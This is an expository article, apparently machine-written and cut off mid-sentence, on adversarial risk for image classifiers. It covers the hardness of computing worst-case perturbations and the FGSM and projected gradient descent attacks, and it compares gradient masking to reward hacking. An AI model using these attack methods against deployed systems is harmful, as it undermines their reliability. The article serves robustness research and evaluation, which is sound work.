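# Estimating worst-case adversarial perturbations: projected gradient descent, other attacks, and what they miss

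## What adversarial risk is and what an attack measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers and alterations too small for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013) found such alterations by searching for the change that most increased a network's prediction error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) added an imperceptibly faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, labelled it a gibbon. Surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprint the picture. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli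 (*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, 2026) judge that after a decade of work networks are still "nowhere near as robust as human vision".

Adversarial risk is a model's expected loss when an adversary replaces each input with the worst input within a set of allowed changes. It is the usual measure of how exposed a model is, but evaluators usually cannot compute it. Instead, they run an attack, an algorithm that searches for bad inputs, and report the loss on the inputs it finds. Because the attack may miss the worst inputs, the reported loss can be lower than the adversarial risk but not higher, and the size of the gap is unknown.

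### The classifier and the changes an evaluation allows

To a classifier, an image is a long list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes and a common test bed for this research, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three color values each, so an input x has 3,072 coordinates. For each class k the network computes a score z_k(x), called a logit, and its answer is the class with the highest logit. A further step converts the logits to probabilities that add up to 1. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit:

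$$m(x,y) = z_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x)$$

Suppose a network is shown a picture of a cat and assigns a logit of 5.1 to "cat" and 4.3 to the runner-up, "dog". The margin is the difference, 0.8. A negative margin means a wrong answer, so an attacker tries to push the margin below zero.

A loss function turns the network's output and the correct label y into a penalty. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Cross-entropy, the usual loss in training, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true class. It varies smoothly and has no upper limit.

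The evaluator must also specify which changes δ the adversary may make to x. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models, calls the set of allowed changes the perturbation set. Usually it is a norm ball, which allows every point within a distance ε of the original input, and its shape depends on how distance is measured. In the ℓ∞ ball, each coordinate can change by at most ε. In the ℓ2 ball, the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, can be at most ε.

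For CIFAR-10 the most common choice is the ℓ∞ ball with ε = 8/255. Image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these values to between 0 and 1, so 8/255 means eight steps of brightness, about 3% of the range. All 3,072 values in an image may change by that much at once. The leaderboard's ℓ2 limit for the same images is 0.5. Spread evenly, a change of that size moves each value by only about 2.3 steps, but an adversary may also put the whole change into one value and move it by 127 steps. A model can do well in one ball and badly in the other, so a robustness figure means very little without its norm and ε.

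Using a small ball assumes that no allowed change alters what the picture shows. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of a successful adversarial example in the literature. Each compares the model's answer on the altered input with a different reference: its answer on the original, the true label of the original, or the true label of the altered input. The three definitions agree if the model was right on the original and the true label is constant within the ball, but neither condition holds in general. Evaluations of image classifiers nearly always use the original's label because it is the only one available. The 2023 thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* shows that, under this convention, a classifier that is correct on every possible input can still have positive adversarial risk, since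 some inputs lie close to a real boundary between classes.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best model at a perturbation budget of 8/255. From this small study, they estimated that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of adversarial images. Zero risk is therefore probably not a sensible target at this budget, and some of what an evaluation counts as error is the model responding to a real change in the image.

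### Three kinds of risk

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, reach adversarial risk by way of two simpler quantities. Write f_θ for a model with parameters θ, L for the loss, and D for the distribution that inputs and labels come from. Ordinary machine learning tries to make the expected risk small:

$$R_{\text{exp}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

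This is an average, and a model with a low average may do arbitrarily badly on any particular input. Where a single failure would be a catastrophe one would rather know the worst-case risk, the highest loss on any input that can occur at all:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(\theta) = \sup_{(x,y)\in \mathrm{supp}(D)} L(f_\theta(x),y)$$

Here "sup", the supremum, is for practical purposes the maximum, and supp(D) is the set of inputs and labels that D can produce. This definition is hard to use directly. The time needed for a naive search through all inputs can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates. The search also requires knowing in advance which inputs can occur and what their correct labels are, but the correct labeling is what the model is supposed to learn. Under the 0–1 loss, moreover, one mistake on one possible input sets the worst-case risk to 1, so nearly every real classifier would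 get the same score.

Adversarial risk keeps the search for the worst input but confines it to the neighborhood N_ε(x) of each example:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{x'\in N_\varepsilon(x)} L(f_\theta(x'),y)\Big]$$

The supremum is inside the expectation, so the adversary chooses a separate perturbation for each image after seeing it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, call this search for one input the inner maximization. Restricting the search to a ball around a known example removes both obstacles, at least partly. The example's label is already known, and if ε is small enough, its neighbors have the same label. We can then search with general-purpose optimization methods such as projected gradient descent, which increases the loss in small steps while staying inside the ball.

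Adversarial risk is never below expected risk, because each input's neighborhood includes the unaltered input. Uesato and colleagues also place it below worst-case risk, but they count only neighbors that could occur under D. Evaluators cannot check whether an image with a faint pattern on it could occur under D, and they normally search the whole ball, so the second inequality is better read as a motivation than as a fact about reported numbers.

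The local definition covers only a fixed collection of points and their surroundings, and a model may still fail on an unusual photograph that is near none of them. It also assumes an adversary who receives a random image and has to disguise any change to it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that real attackers seldom work under such rules. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to escape automatic detection, because viewers will tolerate the visible changes. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that the norm ball is a poor match for real threats but defend it as a necessary test. A model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, though resistance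 inside it does not imply resistance to them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, take the same view and add that even this "toy" problem is largely unsolved.

Adversarial risk is also still an average over examples. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, object that a statement such as "90% robust accuracy at 4/255" gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack. Two models may both fail on 10% of images, one after changes of a single brightness step and the other only at the edge of the ball. Carlini and colleagues describe an alternative measure, the average or median size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. It distinguishes these two cases, but the search it requires is no easier than the one for adversarial risk.

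### Surrogate risk and obscurity

In practice an evaluator picks an attack A, which takes the model and a labeled example and returns one altered input A(θ, x, y) inside the ball. The average loss on these inputs is the surrogate risk:

$$R_{\text{sur}}(\theta,A) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\big[L(f_\theta(A(\theta,x,y)),y)\big]$$

Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the two risks the model's obscurity to that attack:

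$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta,A) = R_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - R_{\text{sur}}(\theta,A)$$

Obscurity cannot be negative, because the attack returns one point in the neighborhood, and the loss at that point cannot exceed the highest loss in the neighborhood. This holds for each example, and therefore for the average over examples.

Suppose an evaluator attacks 1,000 test images and the model misclassifies 400 of the results, including any images it already got wrong without a change. The 0–1 adversarial risk on these images is then at least 0.40. For the other 600, the evaluator knows only that this run of this attack found no error. The risk could be anywhere from 0.40, if none of the 600 has an adversarial example within the ball, to 1, if all of them do. The obscurity is therefore between 0 and 0.60. If a better attack makes the model misclassify 550 of the same images, the risk is at least 0.55,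 and the obscurity to the original attack is at least 0.15.

Papers more often report the complement, robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, here 60%. Because the measured risk is a lower bound, robust accuracy is an upper bound, so at most 60% of these images are truly safe. Some authors, including Salvatore and colleagues, use "robust accuracy" only for the true share and treat the attack's result as an estimate of it, but they also note that any error in the estimate makes it too high. A lower bound on the share of safe images requires a mathematical proof for each input, known as a certified bound.

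If a model misclassifies 400 of 1,000 unaltered images drawn at random, 40% is an unbiased estimate of its ordinary error rate. The true rate is about as likely to be a little higher as a little lower. A 95% confidence interval extends about three percentage points to each side, and a larger sample narrows it. An attack evaluation also has sampling error, but using more test images only makes the estimate of the surrogate risk more precise. Testing a million images would show very precisely how often this attack succeeds, but it would not reduce the obscurity, which is the gap between the surrogate risk and the true adversarial risk.

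Trying perturbations at random does not help either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system would look the same as one that never fails. An adversary who searches for the failure may still find it quickly.

### What success and failure prove

Anyone can check a successful attack by measuring the distance between the original and altered images, running the model on the altered one and comparing its answer with the label. How the attacker found the image does not matter. When an attack fails, the model may have no adversarial example near that input, or it may have one that the attack is too weak to find. Measured robust accuracy would be high in both cases. Mądry and colleagues note that one can never be certain that an attack has found the "most adversarial"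 example. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works, and nobody can run all of them.

A single adversarial example refutes some claims of robustness but not others. Jung and Szyller point out that a reported accuracy of 60% allows for failures, so one fooled image does not contradict it. To refute that figure for a set of 1,000 images, a critic has to fool more than 400 of the same images within the same ball. But one counterexample inside the certified region is enough to refute a certified claim about a particular input.

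Uesato and colleagues recommend asking, of any new model, whether the evaluation would have found adversarial inputs if there were any. This is often easier to reason about than the risk itself, because it depends on known features of the model and the attack. They call a model transparent if some computationally efficient attack has low obscurity against it, and they advise developers to prefer such models because a good score on any other model carries little information.

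Developers who choose models by surrogate risk can end up favoring obscurity without intending to. Surrogate risk equals adversarial risk minus obscurity, so it can fall either because adversarial risk falls or because obscurity rises. Suppose one model has an adversarial risk of 0.50 and an obscurity of 0.05, and another has an adversarial risk of 0.90 and an obscurity of 0.60. Their surrogate risks are 0.45 and 0.30, so a developer who keeps the model with the lower surrogate risk will keep the second, even though its adversarial risk is much higher. Repeating the comparison over dozens of candidates gives more chances for the same mistake.

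Training can produce the effect without any choice between finished models. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) considered a flexible model trained to minimize its loss on the output of a fast attack that treats the loss as linear. They showed that this objective has at least two very different solutions. One is a model with no nearby input of high loss. The other is a model whose loss curves so sharply near the data that the linear approximation fails and the attack's output is nearly harmless. This second model weakens the attack itself rather than just memorizing its usual patterns. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which an agent achieves its formal objective through behavior its designer never wanted.

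### What the attacker may know

Attacks also differ in their access to the model. A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each input value changes. A black-box attack relies only on the model's outputs, or on perturbations made against another model, which may fool this one too. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines the white-box attacker more broadly, as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. It places a range of gray-box attackers between white-box and black-box, such as one who knows the architecture but not the weights.

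Evaluators prefer white-box access, even though black-box attacks are more practical against a commercial service, because the supremum in the definition of adversarial risk covers every point in the ball, including points an outsider would be unlikely to find. To get close to that supremum, an evaluator should use all the available information. Carlini and colleagues also appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even when the enemy knows how it works. The method of defense has to be public, but the defender may keep a small secret, such as a key or random numbers drawn afresh for each input, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the model.

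A model that is robust to every white-box attacker is also robust to every black-box attacker, since a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can. But if the model's gradients are useless, a particular white-box attack that relies on them may find fewer errors than a black-box attack that only queries the model's outputs. Whichever attack finds more errors gives the better lower bound on adversarial risk.

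## Why the worst perturbation is hard to compute

For a linear model, anyone can write down the worst perturbation exactly. Suppose the model's score is w·x + b, where w holds one weight for each input coordinate, and the adversary may change each coordinate by at most ε. A change δ adds w·δ to the score, and each coordinate contributes its own term w_iδ_i whatever happens to the others. The adversary therefore moves every coordinate to the edge of the ball, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative:

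$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} w\cdot\delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

With w = (2, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the best change is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which raises the score by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. In an ℓ2 ball of the same radius, the best change points along w and raises the score by ε times the length of w, or about 0.23.

Small weights add up when there are many coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so an adversary with ε = 8/255 can move the score by about 0.96 when the average absolute weight is only 0.01.

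A linear classifier with ten classes needs nine such calculations per image, one for each wrong class. The true class's logit lead over a wrong class is a linear function of the image, and the formula gives the most an adversary can reduce that lead. The image has an adversarial example exactly when this reduction is larger than the lead for at least one wrong class. The evaluator can therefore compute the exact error rate under attack.

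For a neural network, the formula is only an approximation. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) gives the general version. If the loss is replaced by its linear approximation at x, the largest increase is ε times a norm of the gradient (for the ℓ∞ ball, the sum of its absolute values). This is accurate only if the loss stays close to that approximation throughout the ball.

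### Concavity, and how ReLU layers destroy it

A function does not have to be linear to be easy to maximize. It is enough that it is concave, which means that its graph never dips below the straight line joining two of its points:

$$g(\lambda a + (1-\lambda) b) \;\ge\; \lambda\, g(a) + (1-\lambda)\, g(b) \qquad \text{for } 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Suppose a search over a norm ball stops at a, although another point b in the ball has a higher value. The segment from a to b lies inside the ball, and by the inequality, g is higher than g(a) at every point on the segment after a. Some of those points are as close to a as we like, so a is not a local maximum, which is a point where g is at least as high as at all allowed points nearby. Every local maximum of a concave function is therefore a global one, and a method that climbs until it reaches a local maximum has found the worst perturbation.

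Neural networks lose this property because of their activation functions. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, t), leaving positive numbers unchanged and turning negative ones into zero. Its graph is flat and then bends upward, so it dips below any line that joins points on the two sides of the bend. Adding two ReLUs can already create a local maximum that stops a search. The sum ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) equals |t|, which between −1 and 2 has a local maximum of 1 at the left end and its global maximum of 2 at the right end. A search that climbs from −0.5 moves left and stops at the local maximum. Later layers also subtract ReLU outputs, which adds downward bends, so a whole network is usually neither concave nor convex (a convex function's graph never rises above a line joining two of its points, between those points).

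At any input, each ReLU is either active or inactive. Within the region of inputs that share one pattern of active and inactive units, the network is linear apart from a constant, and linear programming can find the best point. The difficulty is the number of patterns, which can reach 2^n for n ReLUs. The gradient also provides little information about the next region because, as *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025) notes, it is constant within each region. On a smooth function, by contrast, a shrinking gradient is a sign that a search may be near a poor stopping point.

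### A network with a misleading maximum

Consider a network with four inputs, each between 0 and 1:

$$g(x) = |x_1 - x_2| + |x_2 - x_3| + |x_3 - x_4| + |x_4 - x_1|$$

Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so the network has eight. The allowed inputs form the cube [0,1]^4, which is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

At (0, 0, 1, 1) the four terms are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so g = 2. To see that this is a local maximum, move the coordinates inward by amounts a, b, c and d, to (a, b, 1−c, 1−d). As long as none of these amounts exceeds 0.5, the sum works out to

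$$g = 2 - 2\min(a,b) - 2\min(c,d)$$

which is never more than 2. A search that starts from this corner must move some coordinate more than halfway across the cube before it can find anything better. Yet at (0, 1, 0, 1) all four terms equal 1 and g = 4, the global maximum, since no term can exceed 1.

There is a path out of the corner along which g never decreases. Changing x1 alone leaves g at exactly 2 all the way to (1, 0, 1, 1), and lowering x4 from there raises g to 4. But a method that follows increases in g has none to follow on the first part of this path. Projected gradient descent can end at 2 or at 4, depending on where it starts.

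Suppose g is the loss and the model misclassifies the input whenever g exceeds 3. An attack that stops at (0, 0, 1, 1) finds a loss of 2 and no error, although the ball contains one. Its obscurity on this input is 2.

### From four inputs to any graph

If we draw the four inputs as the corners of a square and set each one to 0 or 1, g counts the sides whose two ends differ. A cut divides a graph's points into two groups, and its size is the number of connections between the groups. The local maximum above is a cut of size 2 and the global maximum is a cut of size 4.

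Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives the same construction for any graph, with one input per point and two ReLUs per connection:

$$g_G(x) = \sum_{\{i,j\}\in E} |x_i - x_j|, \qquad \max_{x\in[0,1]^n} g_G(x) = \text{size of the largest cut of } G$$

When all coordinates but one are fixed, the sum is a convex function of the remaining coordinate, so it is highest when that coordinate is 0 or 1. Setting each coordinate in turn to whichever of these values gives the larger sum never lowers the sum, and it ends at a corner of the cube, which represents a cut.

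The largest cut of a square is easy to find, because putting neighboring corners in opposite groups cuts every side. In a triangle, two of the three corners must share a group, so at least one side stays uncut. In a large graph with many overlapping triangles, nobody knows a fast way to choose which connections to leave uncut. Trying every corner of the cube is infeasible, because with 3,072 inputs it has about 10^925 corners.

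Finding the largest cut is an NP-hard problem. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that can be checked in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. Under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method, so no such method always finds the worst perturbation of a ReLU network. A small ε doesn't make the worst case easier, because larger weights in the first layer can reproduce the same problem within a ball of any radius.

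### Exact answers

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) posed the broader problem of deciding whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Searching an ℓ∞ ball for an adversarial example is a case of this problem, because the ball is a set of linear constraints on the input and "the logit for dog is at least the logit for cat" is a linear constraint on the output.

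They argued that the problem is NP-complete by translating 3-SAT into it. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Katz and colleagues represent true as 1 and false as 0, and compute each clause from its three entries q as

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3))$$

The value of each clause is 1 if at least one of its entries is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The network adds up these values, and the total reaches the number of clauses only if the assignment satisfies all of them.

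But a network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which the printed proof handles incorrectly. To keep each input x close to 0 or 1, the proof adds the expression max(0, τ − x) + max(0, x − 1 + τ) for a tiny τ and requires its value to lie between 0 and τ. But at x = 1/2 the expression is 0, which the constraint allows. If every input is 1/2, the entries in each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true even when no assignment satisfies the formula.

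Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in both halves of the argument, so its conclusion still holds. They also proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, and for networks whose weights and biases are limited to one negative value, zero and one positive value.

Katz and colleagues allowed any linear constraints on the input, whereas an evaluation of adversarial risk restricts the input to a ball. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) adapted the argument to the set used in an ℓ∞ evaluation, in which each coordinate has its own lower and upper limit. The paper's lemma is that maximizing the loss over such a set is NP-hard for some ReLU networks, assuming that the loss at a given point can be computed in polynomial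 time, as it can in practice. The lemma is stated for some choice of weights, but it is best read as a claim about a family of networks of growing size, since a computer could store the answer for any single network.

An adversarial example is easy to check once an attack has found it. Deciding whether the network keeps its answer throughout the region is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer, according to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024). The class coNP contains the problems in which a "no" answer has easily checked evidence. Unless NP and coNP are equal, which few researchers expect, some robust networks have no reasonably short proof of their robustness.

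### Approximate answers

Even approximating the maximum can be hard. For the cut networks above, a simple method always finds a cut at least half as large as the largest, but this guarantee fails for general networks, which can subtract as well as add. If each connection in the graph has a positive or negative weight that multiplies its term |x_i − x_j|, the network has a positive output somewhere in the cube only if some cut has a positive total weight. Deciding whether such a cut exists is NP-complete. Any method that always came within a fixed factor of the maximum, however large the factor, could be used to decide this, because it would have to return zero when the maximum is zero and a positive number otherwise. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network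 within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard.

An alternative measure is the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) showed that this is also hard to approximate, at least when size is measured by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to the input. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate it to within a factor slightly below ln n, where n is the number of neurons. The theorem concerns the limit of large n. For a sense of scale, ln n is about 9.2 for 10,000 neurons.

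Their proof starts from Set Cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible that together include every element. The network has one input for each set, and all inputs start at 0. Its output becomes positive only when the inputs close to 1 correspond to sets that cover every element. Raising an input from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the ℓ1 distance, so the smallest successful perturbation is about as large as the smallest cover. An upper bound guaranteed to be within a given factor of the smallest perturbation becomes a lower bound when divided by that factor, so the theorem limits certified bounds as much as attacks. Weng and colleagues did not extend the theorem to the ℓ∞ ball.

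### Few inputs, narrow layers and smooth activations

Even if natural images varied in only a few independent ways, the worst perturbation could still be hard to compute. A network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons has at most on the order of n^d linear regions, so a computer can search all of them when d is small. With 100 neurons, that is about a million regions for three inputs, but 10^20 for ten. Froese and colleagues show that no method can keep d out of the exponent if the exponential time hypothesis is true. This hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, is that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Searching region by region is then essentially the fastest method that works on every network.

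Depth can make the problem hard even when the input has only one dimension. Froese and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a network with a single input ever has a positive output is NP-hard if the number of layers can grow. Each layer can fold the line of possible inputs back on itself, so the number of linear pieces can double with each layer. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that deciding whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with at most four neurons per layer and a box of allowed inputs.

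Smooth activation functions do help under one condition. Sinha and colleagues replace the hard limit on the perturbation by a penalty, so that the adversary maximizes

$$\ell(z) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|z - z_0\|_2^2$$

where z_0 is the original input, ℓ is the loss and γ sets the price of moving away. If the gradient of the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the loss can bend upward only so fast. With γ above L, the downward bend of the penalty outweighs it everywhere. The whole expression is then strongly concave, and gradient ascent quickly finds its single maximum. No γ is large enough for a ReLU network, because a ReLU's gradient jumps at the bend.

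The condition in effect restricts the method to small perturbations, because a large penalty keeps the perturbed input close to the original. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, Sinha and colleagues found that the expression was strongly concave for 98% of the training images at their main setting. At a setting that allowed larger perturbations, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of the images. The argument also depends on Euclidean distance. A penalty based on the ℓ∞ norm does not bend downward in every direction, so the guarantee does not cover the most common perturbation set.

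Without such a penalty, smoothness does not make the problem easy. Bournez and colleagues extend their hardness result to networks with six neurons per layer and common smooth activations, including tanh, the sigmoid and GELU. They show that for these networks the problem is still NP-complete in a version with some tolerance, which asks whether an output can come within δ of the forbidden region or all outputs stay more than 2δ away.

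Restricting the adversary can simplify the problem more than restricting the network. In *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Goyal and Dutta (2026) consider networks whose neurons output only −1 or +1, and an adversary who covers a rectangle of the image. Deciding whether the network can be fooled is NP-complete if the adversary may choose each covered pixel separately, but takes only polynomial time if all the covered pixels must have the same color. As the shared color varies, each neuron in the first layer switches at most once, and later layers can change only where a first-layer neuron switches. For each position of the rectangle, the evaluator therefore has to test only one color between neighboring switching points.

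### From the hardest networks to typical ones

All these theorems concern the hardest network in some family, usually a network built to encode a puzzle. Such networks may be hard only because of exact coincidences among their weights, which a little noise would destroy. There is a precedent in linear programming, where the simplex method is slow on specially built problems but fast, on average, after small random changes to their numbers.

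Soltanalian tested this idea for exact verification, which either finds a violating input or proves that none exists. In his model, an adversary picks a network with weights between −1 and 1, and every weight and bias then receives random noise with standard deviation 2^−11, about 0.0005. He proves that, even for networks with one hidden layer, no exact method has polynomial expected running time on every such network unless fast randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

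The proof encodes a formula with m clauses so that the signal grows along with the noise. The network's maximum is m/3 if some assignment satisfies the formula, and at most 0.3m if every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. Even telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. A threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, on each side, while the noise shifts the output by no more than about 0.009m on average. The chance that noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). This network also avoids the difficulty with inputs of 1/2, because inputs far from the middle raise its output, and rounding each input to 0 or 1 never lowers it.

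Noise alone therefore does not make the problem easy, but Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard, and image classifiers are not trained to encode logic puzzles. Hardness theorems also rule out only fast methods that always succeed. An attack could find the worst perturbation for 99% of the images in a test set without contradicting them, and exact solvers can find it for some small networks. The theorems are a reason not to expect a general guarantee from any fast attack, but they don't show how far a particular attack falls short on a particular model.

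### When gradient ascent provably succeeds

For networks with random weights, simple gradient methods come with proofs of success. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) contains a particularly clear argument for random convolutional networks, the type that image classifiers commonly use. Take a network with one output, whose sign is its answer. With high probability, three facts hold for constants a and C that may depend on the architecture:

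- The output at the original input is at most a in absolute value.
- The gradient there has length at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient therefore has length at least 2C/3 throughout this neighborhood. If the output is positive, following the downhill direction for a distance of 2a/C lowers it by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. This is more than a, so the sign must flip. The same paper also proves that one large step is enough. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) had already proved a one-step result for networks with one hidden layer, after Daniely and Schacham studied attacks with several steps.

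These proofs guarantee that the search finds an adversarial example, but not necessarily the worst one. They also concern undefended networks. Training against an attack can break the conditions these proofs rely on, either by making the gradient small or by making it change quickly near the data, as in the sharply curved solution that Tramèr and colleagues described. Networks trained against one-step attacks can resist those attacks and still fail against attacks with several steps.

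Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, study projected gradient ascent on a network with one hidden layer, random weights, a squared-error loss and the softplus activation, a smoothed ReLU. They prove that, for a small enough ℓ2 ball, the method comes close to a local maximum in a polynomial number of steps with high probability. If the radius is smaller still, the surface of the ball has only one local maximum, so the method finds the worst perturbation.

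The reason is much the same as for a linear model. In a small ball around the input, the gradient of such a network never vanishes and points in nearly the same direction everywhere, so the search moves outward until it reaches the surface. A point on the surface can be a local maximum only if the gradient there points straight out of the ball. When the gradient's direction hardly varies, all such points lie close together, and when it varies little enough, there is only one.

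The theorem's assumptions are far from practice. The number of hidden neurons must grow at least as fast as d^(5/2) for d inputs, which is about 500 million neurons for a CIFAR-10 image, up to a constant the theorem does not specify. The theorem also assumes random weights, which describe a network at the start of training, and Deng and colleagues expect the landscape to become much more complicated later. In their experiments on MNIST, escaping a bad starting point became significantly harder after many rounds of adversarial training.

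The case for using gradient ascent on trained networks therefore rests on experiments. Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and reached similar losses each time. Higher maxima may still exist in parts of the ball that gradient steps rarely start from or lead to.

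## Running projected gradient descent step by step

The simplest gradient attack treats a network as if it were linear. Take an image x with label y, keep the network's weights fixed, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g\cdot\delta$$

Maximizing this is the linear problem again, with the gradient in place of the weights. In an ℓ∞ ball, the best change therefore moves every coordinate by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign:

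$$x_{\text{FGSM}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced this attack as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs only one gradient per image, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

Suppose the gradient is g = (0.8, −0.002, 0.1) and ε = 0.03. FGSM changes the image by (0.03, −0.03, 0.03). The second coordinate has almost no effect on the loss, but it moves as far as the first because an ℓ∞ ball lets each coordinate change by up to ε regardless of the others. In an ℓ2 ball, a larger change to one coordinate leaves less room to change the others, so nearly all of the change should go to the first. The best change is then ε times the gradient divided by its length, as *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives for ℓ2 attacks. Here it is about (0.0298, −0.0001, 0.0037).

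For logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation. In the paper that introduced FGSM, a logistic regression model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST had an error rate of 1.6%. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. On a neural network for all ten digits, FGSM with the same ε produced an error rate of 89.4%.

FGSM measures the gradient at one point and jumps to the edge of the ball. If the gradient changes along the way, the jump may pass over the worst point or go to the wrong corner. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) strongly discourage using FGSM for either attack or defense.

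### Small steps and projection

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient before each one. If x^t is the image after t steps, the next image is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_S\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t),y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size and S is the perturbation set around the original image. The projection Π_S replaces a point outside S with the closest point in S. FGSM is the special case of taking a single step from the original image with α = ε.

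The attack is called gradient descent even though it increases the loss, L. Optimization researchers usually state their problems as minimization, and maximizing L is the same as minimizing −L. Gradient descent on −L subtracts the gradient of −L, and so adds the gradient of L. Mądry and colleagues therefore describe the attack as PGD "on the negative loss function". The attack changes the image, unlike ordinary training, which uses gradient descent to lower the loss by changing the weights. Some papers call the repeated step the basic iterative method.

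PGD uses the sign of the gradient for the same reason FGSM does. Among all steps that move no coordinate by more than α, the sign step raises the linear approximation of the loss the most. Taking the sign also makes the step length independent of the gradient's size, which can be tiny when the network is very confident. For ℓ2 attacks, Mądry and colleagues step along the gradient itself but rescale it to a fixed length, so α alone still determines how far the image moves.

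Both projections are simple. Write z for the point after a step and x for the original image. In the ℓ∞ ball, the projection clips each coordinate separately:

$$\Pi_\infty(z)_i = \min\big(\max(z_i,\; x_i-\varepsilon),\; x_i+\varepsilon\big)$$

With ε = 0.1, a pixel that began at 0.5 and has reached 0.63 goes back to 0.6. In the ℓ2 ball, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation when it is too long:

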